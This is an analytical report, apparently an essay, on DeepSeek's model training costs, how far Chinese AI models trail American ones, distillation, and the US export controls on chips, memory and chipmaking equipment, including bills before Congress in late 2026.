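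Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. Older methods often used a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the scores. DeepSeek replaced it with the group average, which saved memory and compute.

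With this method alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its answers grew longer during training as it began to check its own work, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and more rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1, but only 30% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, against 47% for o1.

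### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated the cost of both models by multiplying the hours its H800s ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The R1 figures come from a revised version of the paper, which also appeared in *Nature*.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
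| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The chip-hours reported for V3's main training are plausible. Dividing the model's 3.3 × 10²⁴ training calculations by those hours gives about 340 trillion a second for each chip, roughly 35% of an H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers. Outsiders can check V3's size by downloading it, but they can't verify how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on.

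But the $5.6 million is only the cost of V3's final training run. The V3 report excludes earlier research and experiments, and the figure doesn't cover salaries. It also leaves out most of the work on reasoning. DeepSeek used an early R1 model to teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 GPU hours listed for V3's post-training can hardly include the time spent making that model, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

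The company's total spending was far larger. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Renting that many for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $876 million, 157 times the famous figure. If all of them were as fast as an H800 and worked together perfectly, they could have trained V3 in a little over two days.

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have since accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, which they say let it understate V3's cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Distillation could have saved DeepSeek a lot of research and data collection, but the $5.6 million did not include research. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says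 it didn't deliberately add such text in the last phase of V3's main training.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group quoted by Osmonbekov, thinks Chinese labs found more efficient forms of attention because they had less compute, while American labs had enough to be wasteful. V3 partly supports this. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around links that Nvidia had slowed because of American rules. But using a few experts at a time and compressing the stored text save money on any chip, so American labs had reason to use them too. The coarse rounding is a feature of Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the H100s that American labs were using.

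Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that V3's cost was roughly what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about four a year. V3 came out less than a year after the American models it resembled, so it should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged that it was worse than those models by an amount worth about another factor of two in training cost, so an eightfold drop in cost would have been normal. His company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper.

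This conclusion depends on his guesses. If costs were only halving each year and V3 was as good as Sonnet, one would expect V3 to cost more than half as much as Sonnet, and DeepSeek's result would look exceptional.

Amodei also thinks that labs spend what they save through efficiency on better models, and American labs could adopt the methods DeepSeek had published. In his hypothetical example, a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the $10 million model would solve 60% and, if the pattern continued, the $100 million model would solve 80%. The smaller lab would match the larger lab's old score but still trail that lab by 20 points. The gain would therefore help China a great deal if 60% was enough for its purposes, but very little if only the lead mattered.

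Another reply to the critics is that the test came too early. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023 and was still selling the H20 there when R1 came out. Amodei thought DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as the big American labs, so the controls had not yet left it with much less compute than they had. He expected the gap to grow much wider with the next generation of clusters. Anyone who makes this reply accepts that the controls had done little to hold DeepSeek back by January 2025. Comparing chip counts also probably makes DeepSeek look closer to the American labs than it was. If 30,000 of its 50,000 chips were H20s, each with about 15% of an H100's computing power, all 50,000 would add up to only 24,500 H100e.

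Liang blamed the chip controls in 2024, in the remark that Alperovitch later cited to Congress. He said more at a closed meeting with investors in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July, and an investor confirmed it was genuine, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li and Wen, 2026). According to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 Hopper chips, was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, and was trying to catch up using a twentieth of the compute. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives his range as six to 18 months and reports that he did not blame a lack of talent.

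Liang was raising money, which gave him a reason to describe DeepSeek's lag as something more chips would fix, but he had said much the same in 2024, when DeepSeek wasn't looking for outside investors. He also told the investors that research on reasoning takes few chips and mostly needs ideas. This fits Amodei's explanation of R1. He said that training models to reason was so new that several labs could make large gains for very little money, and he expected this to end quickly as labs spent more.

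### DeepSeek's later models

In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2 and reported that it was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5 on reasoning tests. A version that used more compute reached gold-medal level at international olympiads in mathematics and programming. However, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) acknowledges that the model had less world knowledge than the best American models, and attributes this to "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning less arithmetic during training. The model also needed to generate more tokens to match the quality of their answers, which takes more inference compute.

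DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out as a preview in April 2026, 16 months after V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the size of its larger version, V4-Pro, and the amount of text DeepSeek trained it on:

| | V3 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Training compute, by the same formula | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

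DeepSeek's training compute tripled in those 16 months, but keeping pace with the 4.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found for frontier models would have required an almost sevenfold increase. The formula leaves out the trial-and-error training that follows, for which labs now use much more compute than they did for R1. Still, this shortfall is the clearest sign that DeepSeek has had trouble scaling up. According to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026), Liang told investors that DeepSeek's compute could support only models with tens of billions of parameters. He probably meant the parameters used per token.

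V4 was also much more efficient. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needed 27% as much compute as V3.2 for each new token and 10% as much memory to store the text. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best American models by three to six months in reasoning. Amodei had put V3 seven to ten months behind, so the lag hadn't obviously grown along with the compute gap. But the two estimates come from rival companies using different tests, and Liang gave investors a much longer estimate weeks after V4 came out.

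DeepSeek couldn't offer V4-Pro widely at first. According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". DeepSeek expected the price to fall once Huawei delivered more Ascend 950 systems. Huawei confirmed that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training. Quartz (2026) notes that outsiders don't know how much of V4's training ran on Huawei's chips and how much on Nvidia's.

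By then DeepSeek could no longer rely on chips it had bought legally. Its attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips had failed, and traces that Unemployment Labs found in DeepSeek's 2026 models suggest that the company used Nvidia's Blackwells, which the US government had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. This supports the view that V3 came too early to test the controls, but it also suggests that some chips got past them.

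DeepSeek's position had weakened further by November 2026. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that R1 came second on a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in January 2025, one point behind o1. V4.1 Flash came 14th in October 2026. The comparison is a little unfair because Flash is DeepSeek's smaller model and Artificial Analysis had changed its index, but nearly seven months after V4 there was still no new Pro version. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) describes a wider slowdown in new models at Chinese labs that are short of compute and are turning to apps and agent software for growth.

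Agents add to the shortage. DeepSeek's agent software had 1.54 million users on November 4, and they used about 92 trillion tokens, or 60 million each, though much of that was probably earlier text that the agents reread. Later that month, DeepSeek started limiting conversations on its app and website, citing a lack of capacity, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026).

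DeepSeek may be slow partly by choice. Liang calls restraint his core strategy. He has put little effort into consumer products and lets his researchers spend about half their time on their own projects. But if DeepSeek already worked this way when it built V3, that doesn't explain why it fell behind after R1. A lack of money is also a less likely explanation now that Tencent, the battery maker CATL and others have invested. If DeepSeek's next large model is also late, a shortage of chips will be the most likely reason.

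## Whether the controls have held back China's best models

DeepSeek lost ground during 2026, but other Chinese labs advanced. On July 16 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought the American lead had shrunk from between six and eight months to "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Days later, British and American government testers found K3 far behind the best American models at hacking. The two assessments are compatible, because the size of the gap depends heavily on which abilities one compares and how.

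### Why the measures disagree

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that the index gives each test a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of such models, the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))), so a model is expected to score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The index uses the capability values that best fit all the scores at once, and models don't all need to take the same tests.

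For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last day when the leading American model was no more than a point better. This lag averaged seven months up to December 2025. It never fell below four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Epoch AI's scores show a similar gap. V4-Pro scored 149.2 when it came out in April 2026, slightly below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. But V4-Pro wasn't China's best model at the time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 both scored about 151, so CAISI's figure describes DeepSeek's lag better than China's.

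Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the American score as 1,503, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The scores come from a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Like chess ratings, they have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every score would keep the rankings the same but change the 2.7% gap to 1.6%. Votes are a more informative measure. Under the standard chess formula, a gap of about 40 points means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. They may also be voting on tone and layout, and many everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models.

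Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put the gap between US and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026. The state-run newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's estimate was 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, and fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. If the underlying tests have a maximum score, the percentage gap shrinks as both countries' models approach that score, even if the Chinese models stay just as many months behind.

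### From points to months

Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best American model at the time, scored 162.5. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference of 5.15 points corresponds to a lag of 5.15 ÷ 14 × 12 = 4.4 months.

Counting back from K3's release gives the same answer. The first American model to beat K3's score by more than a point was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released 133 days (4.4 months) before K3. K3's score is uncertain, so the lag is too. It would be 5.3 months at the low end of Epoch AI's 90% range for the score (154.7) and 2.8 months at the high end (159.7).

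The same method gives the lag for other Chinese models that set a national record in 2026:

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model more than a point ahead | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 19 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |

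These figures are lower than the average lag over time, because the lag is shortest when a new Chinese model comes out and grows by a day each day until a better one replaces it.

The two methods don't always agree this closely. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months.

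The capability gap can also grow while China's models stay seven months behind, because the frontier is now advancing faster. Before reasoning models arrived, it rose by about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. At the current pace, the same lag means a gap of about 8 points.

### Where Kimi K3 was strong and where it was weak

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the tests covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered hacking, biology or the hardest mathematics. K3 also came third on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which scaling01 used to calculate a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, a mix that favors K3.

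K3 did worse on other tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. In the government hacking tests, it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete, working attack. Supporters of denial worry most about abilities like these, so for their purposes K3 was much further behind than its general scores suggest.

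Comparisons of public models may also understate the American lead, because American labs hold back some of their best models. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, and the company gave it to selected partners in April. By scaling01's estimate, Chinese models would not match it until about March 2027, some 11 months after those partners got it. This is a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. It is extrapolated from past trends, so it is less certain than the backward-looking gap in the table.

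Moonshot improved K3 quickly. In October it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Astra was only briefly the best American model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by December 4, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index. On another index, it reached the level of an American model after 93 days.

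### Why many expect the gap to widen in 2027

Chinese labs are already running late. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times. It instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027 if the company loses its overseas compute, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Tencent has also said its next model will be late, and Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months.

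Slower releases would lengthen the measured lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as K3. If Moonshot were China's only leading lab and each of its models came out 4.4 months behind the frontier, a release every six months would give an average lag of 7.4 months. With a release every 12 months, the lag would average 10.4 months and reach 16.4 just before each new model. Other Chinese labs would fill some of those intervals, so the real increase should be smaller. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) notes, for example, that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same week that the November rule on foreign data centres took effect.

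### Explanations other than the controls

The lag in Chinese models doesn't by itself show that the controls held them back. Epoch AI's scores begin in January 2023, three months after the first chip rule, so they can't be used to compare the lag before and after the controls. Chinese labs also started late on large language models, which probably explains much of the 14-month gap in 2024. But a late start should matter less each year, and Chinese models were still about five months behind in 2026.

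A lack of talent is a weak explanation for why China's best models lag. Neither Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek nor Chris McGuire, who supports the controls, blames it. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University quoted by China Daily, thinks China still has to catch up in fundamental AI architecture and original breakthroughs, but he also includes high-end chips among the areas where it is behind.

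A lack of money is a better explanation, at least for start-ups. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's, according to Caixin Global. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* estimates that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute that year as the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Larger Chinese companies are less constrained. Chan reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose by 60% to $7.6 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and that the company still had plenty of cash.

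Labs outside China show that plentiful chips don't guarantee a frontier model. The French lab Mistral can buy Nvidia's best chips, yet its Medium 3.5 model, released in April 2026, scored 142.5 on the ECI. The first American model to beat that score by more than a point was already 13 months old. Elon Musk's xAI has some of the largest data centres in the world, but Epoch AI scored its August model, Grok 4.6, slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chinese labs might therefore have trailed even without the controls. More chips might still have helped Moonshot, which has clearly used the ones it had better than most.

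The controls were meant to block access to some of those chips. The Information, cited by KIberblick, reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing K3. There are also signs that other Chinese labs used smuggled or rented Blackwell chips to develop their models. The gap measured so far therefore reflects leaky controls, and stricter enforcement might have made it larger.

### Distillation

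Distillation can explain why the gap is so small despite the shortage of compute. A lab that trains its model on a stronger model's answers, or uses the stronger model to grade its model's attempts, can skip some of the experiments the leading lab had to run. In July 2026 Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap this way, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

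Copying could also explain why the lag has been fairly steady. A lab can't start copying a model until the model is available to use, and then it needs some months to collect answers and train on them. Its lag depends partly on that delay, which might be similar whether the lab has a third of the leader's compute or a tenth.

The evidence for distillation's importance is suggestive. scaling01 found that Chinese labs began to improve faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index between August and October 2025, despite having less compute. But the labs might also have trained specifically for the skills that popular rankings test, and catching up is easier than leading even without distillation. The delay to GLM-5.5, reportedly due in part to American safeguards against distillation, is better evidence. Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI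 and Anthropic shut it out, which suggests that it finds distillation useful (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

Copying can't fully explain K3's performance, because K3 beat every American model, including Fable 5, at designing web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing code that makes AI chips run faster. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a reason to stress distillation, since it makes their rivals' success look copied.

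tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, based on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. They put smuggled compute in the second part along with distillation. On this view, the gap in what each country could build by itself is larger than the gap between their models.

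### A rough estimate of the gap without controls

A rough calculation suggests how far behind a lab with less compute might fall. If frontier training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year and Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold annual gain in efficiency is right, the leading labs' training runs become about 17 times as effective each year. A lab that uses the same methods with half the compute would be about three months behind (ln 2 ÷ ln 17 = 0.24 years). A lab with a tenth of the compute would be almost ten months behind.

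Judging by Nvidia's sales before the controls, China might have had almost twice as much compute in early 2026 without them. If its leading labs had shared equally in the increase, the controls would account for roughly three months of their lag, and K3 would have been only a month or two behind. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the compute gap in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. By the same arithmetic, that would add about three months to the lag, broadly in line with the nine-month warning.

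The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because a lab short of chips can still concentrate them on one large training run, and American money would have widened the compute gap anyway. It could be too low because it ignores experiments, which also need chips and lead to better algorithms.

DeepSeek V4 is a reason to doubt that lost compute translates so neatly into months of delay. V4-Pro almost matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the training compute, if Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right. Eight and a half months of progress at Amodei's rate would have made training only 2.7 times as efficient. Unless the estimates are off, DeepSeek must have found the remaining factor of 2.5 elsewhere, perhaps in its own methods or in distillation. If Chinese labs can make up that much, losing more compute might set them back less than three months, or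 it might set them back more once they run out of ways to compensate.

### What would distinguish the explanations

One would expect a steady lag of about five months whether the controls work or do nothing. If they work, Chinese labs would have caught up by now without the controls, but a growing shortage of chips has offset their progress. If they do nothing, the labs lag because they copy and improve on American work after a delay of several months, which they would do with any reasonable number of chips. To tell the two apart, one has to see what happens when access to compute changes and everything else stays the same.

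The November rule comes close to such a test. If limited compute holds Chinese labs back, those that relied on rented foreign chips, such as Moonshot, should slow down more in 2027 than those that trained mainly on chips in China. If all of them slow down equally, something else is probably responsible. American labs tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time, which makes any slowdown harder to attribute to the rule. Zhipu's delay began before the rule could have had much effect, so it is poor evidence about chips.

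Comparing different kinds of tests is one way around this. If distillation is raising Chinese scores, better safeguards against it should lower scores most on skills that a model can easily learn from another's answers, while a chip shortage should do more harm to skills that take a lot of trial and error. Figures for each model's total training compute, including experiments, would help even more, but few leading labs publish them. If Beijing let in a large shipment of H200s and the lag was still five months a year later, that would suggest compute is much less important than supporters of chip denial believe.

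### How earlier forecasts turned out

People made confident predictions about the controls between 2022 and 2024, and enough time has passed to check many of them:

| Date | Who | Forecast or estimate | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nvidia | New licence rules could cost it $400 million in Chinese sales that quarter | Too high: sales of other chips to China made up for most of the loss |
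| January 2023 | Peter Wennink, then head of ASML | China would eventually develop the machines it couldn't buy | Undecided: scientists have reportedly built an EUV prototype, but no factory is known to use one |
| May 2023 | Jensen Huang of Nvidia | China would build its own chips if it couldn't buy American ones | Partly right: Chinese suppliers had 41% of the home market in 2025 but couldn't meet demand |
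| December 2023 | Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary | She would restrict any chip redesigned to get round the AI limits the very next day | Wrong: Nvidia sold the H20 until April 2025 |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | Chinese companies had enough chips to keep training models for 12 to 18 months | Right: they released strong models throughout 2025, though they also got more chips |
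| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | The United States was two or three years ahead in AI | Too long: Epoch AI's measure never exceeded 14 months |
| June 2024 | Zhang Ping'an of Huawei | China couldn't get 3 nm or 5 nm chips and would do well to master 7 nm | Mostly right: SMIC has moved a little beyond 7 nm, with low yields |
| October 2024 | ASML | China's share of its sales would fall to about 20% in 2025 | Wrong: it was about a third |

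The forecasts about manufacturing have been more accurate than those about models. Zhang understood how hard it would be for SMIC to go further without EUV machines, whereas Schmidt greatly overestimated how long Chinese labs would need to catch up with a published model. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects predictions from online forums, including a more dismissive one that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete in building general AI.

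Huang's forecast is the hardest to judge. Chinese companies did build more of their own chips, as he predicted, but the Chinese government had been funding that effort since long before 2022, so his prediction about the chips would have come true even if the controls had made no difference.

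## Which part of the supply chain to control, and when

If a shortage of compute holds Chinese labs back, Washington still has to decide which part of the supply chain to restrict. It can block finished AI chips or what Chinese companies need to make their own: high-bandwidth memory (HBM), production by foreign contract factories such as TSMC, chipmaking equipment, and the parts and servicing that keep the equipment running. It can also stop Chinese companies from using chips remotely in other countries. By late 2026 American rules covered all six to some degree, but BIS had introduced the rules years apart, and Chinese companies stocked up in between.

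### How the six layers compare

| Layer | Who could supply a substitute | When a control takes effect | Who bears the cost | Whose help Washington needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Huawei and other Chinese designers, with weaker chips in short supply | At once for new chips, but chips already in China keep running | Nvidia and AMD | Taiwan, and countries that smugglers ship through |
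| HBM | China's CXMT, which is only starting | When stockpiles run out | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron | South Korea |
| Contract fabrication | SMIC, at about 7 nm | When stockpiled dies run out | TSMC, Samsung and the chip designers they have to check | Taiwan and South Korea |
| Chipmaking equipment | Chinese toolmakers, mostly for older processes | Over several years | ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American toolmakers | The Netherlands and Japan |
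| Parts and servicing | Chinese parts makers and engineers, for simpler work | Over months or years, as machines wear out | The toolmakers and their suppliers | The Netherlands, Japan, Germany and Switzerland |
| Remote access | Chips inside China | Within weeks or months | Data-centre operators abroad, their lenders and Nvidia | Host countries such as Malaysia and Singapore |

Export controls on finished chips require the least cooperation from allies, because American companies design nearly all the best chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment require the most, because Dutch and Japanese toolmakers can take many of the orders that American toolmakers refuse.

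A ban on new machines works slowly because factories keep running the ones they have. Restrictions on servicing are the only equipment control that affects those older machines, but some of the parts used for servicing come from countries without matching controls. In 2025, Patel and colleagues cited VAT Group, a Swiss maker of vacuum components that could still sell to China.

Remote access is the quickest to cut off, since the owner of a data centre keeps the chips and can turn a tenant away. BIS restricted it on November 19, 2026. Nanos and colleagues write that by December 4, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

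### Where to be strict

One view is that Washington should control chipmaking equipment strictly and chips more loosely. This follows the Bucy report's reasoning, since a chipmaking machine can produce chips for many years and engineers learn from using it, whereas an AI chip soon goes out of date. Chip sales might also take customers from Huawei. BIS moved in this direction in January 2026, when it began considering licences for the H200 while keeping its restrictions on equipment.

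People who expect the next few years of AI to be decisive have a reason to prioritize controls on chips over controls on chipmaking equipment. Blocking the sale of a chipmaking machine today may not reduce China's supply of AI chips until 2028 or later, but blocking a shipment of Nvidia chips reduces it immediately. Chip controls also cause fewer disputes with the Dutch and Japanese. But they give Chinese chipmakers captive customers, so strict chip controls with loose equipment controls are the mix most likely to speed up China's shift to domestically made chips.

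Patel and colleagues want controls on every layer of the supply chain. For example, they think restrictions on CXMT alone would fail because other Chinese companies could take over the most sensitive steps in making HBM. They also want controls to cover parts, packaging companies and the re-export of machines through third countries.

Export controls may not need to cover every layer of the supply chain. An AI chip needs both a processor die and memory, so a severe shortage of either is enough to limit production. If memory was as scarce in 2026 as Patel and colleagues forecast, halving Huawei's supply of dies would not have reduced its AI chip production that year.

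A lab, by contrast, can get compute from several sources, so closing one leaves the others available. By ChinaTalk's count, ending all rentals in early 2026 would have removed about a third of China's compute, or less if the labs had then bought more smuggled chips.

The case for controlling everything is therefore stronger for the ways labs get compute than for the components of a chip. Restricting a second component is still useful in case the bottleneck moves. For example, dies could become the tighter limit if CXMT expands as planned.

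### The bills before Congress

Congress is considering bills on several of these layers. In July 2026 it moved to put three of them into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*) describes Scott's approval as the last the measures needed before going into the package. None of the measures had become law by December 5.

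The most disputed proposal is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Senator Pete Ricketts's office says in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) that the bill aims to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" machines they can't build themselves. The version introduced in April would ban sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended its own rules to their companies. Negotiators have since dropped the outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China, and would instead require it to get an American licence.

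ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of European Union trade ministers on November 30. Germany has its own stake because two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed."

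Europe's existing controls leave a lot out, although Šefčovič also said they have "no leakage", which may be true of the goods they cover. Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that ASML could still sell China its NXT:1980 machines, which can make 7 nm chips, and that some even went to SMIC. The Dutch and Japanese rules also did nothing to stop a buyer in a third country from reselling a machine to China.

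The other two bills concern finished chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips abroad.

The Remote Access Security Act has had less success. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, but The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as still before the Senate Banking Committee. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, the bill would let the government apply export controls to the remote use of American technology, as well as to shipments, when that use could pose a serious security risk. The AI Overwatch Act now contains its own language on remote access, so Congress may address the issue without passing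 the separate bill.

### What gaps and delays gave China

The October 2022 rule restricted an AI chip only if it reached both of two thresholds, a total processing performance of 4,800 and links that carried 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The H800's performance was more than three times the threshold, but its slower links made it legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this loophole in October 2023.

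By ChinaTalk's figures, all legal imports other than the H20 came to about 235,000 H100e, so the A800 and H800 supplied at most that much, which is under a tenth of China's total in early 2026. But they arrived when Chinese labs had few other chips, and they were enough for DeepSeek to train V3.

Japan's equipment controls took effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September, nine and eleven months after the first American rule. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese factories rushed to order years' worth of machines during such gaps, while Japanese suppliers charged extra for fast delivery. This buying helps explain the extra $11 billion a year of foreign equipment that Bonnet and colleagues found. A network of factories that Patel and colleagues attribute to Huawei bought almost no equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion worth in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest customer.

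The memory maker CXMT also stockpiled machines, because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List. As of September 2025, BIS had not done so.

TSMC made chips for Huawei even though American rules already barred it from doing so, which was a failure of enforcement. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies through intermediaries. At two dies each, that would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. They believed in 2025 that TSMC was still unknowingly making server processors and networking chips for Huawei, and that this left more of SMIC's capacity free for AI chips.

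Those dies were useful only with memory, and Chinese companies had time to buy it. BIS announced its HBM controls on December 2, 2024, after months of press reports that they were coming, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and that Samsung shipped 7 million of them that month. At eight stacks per chip, that month's shipments were enough for 875,000 910Cs, or about 690,000 H100e, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for Huawei's entire output in 2026.

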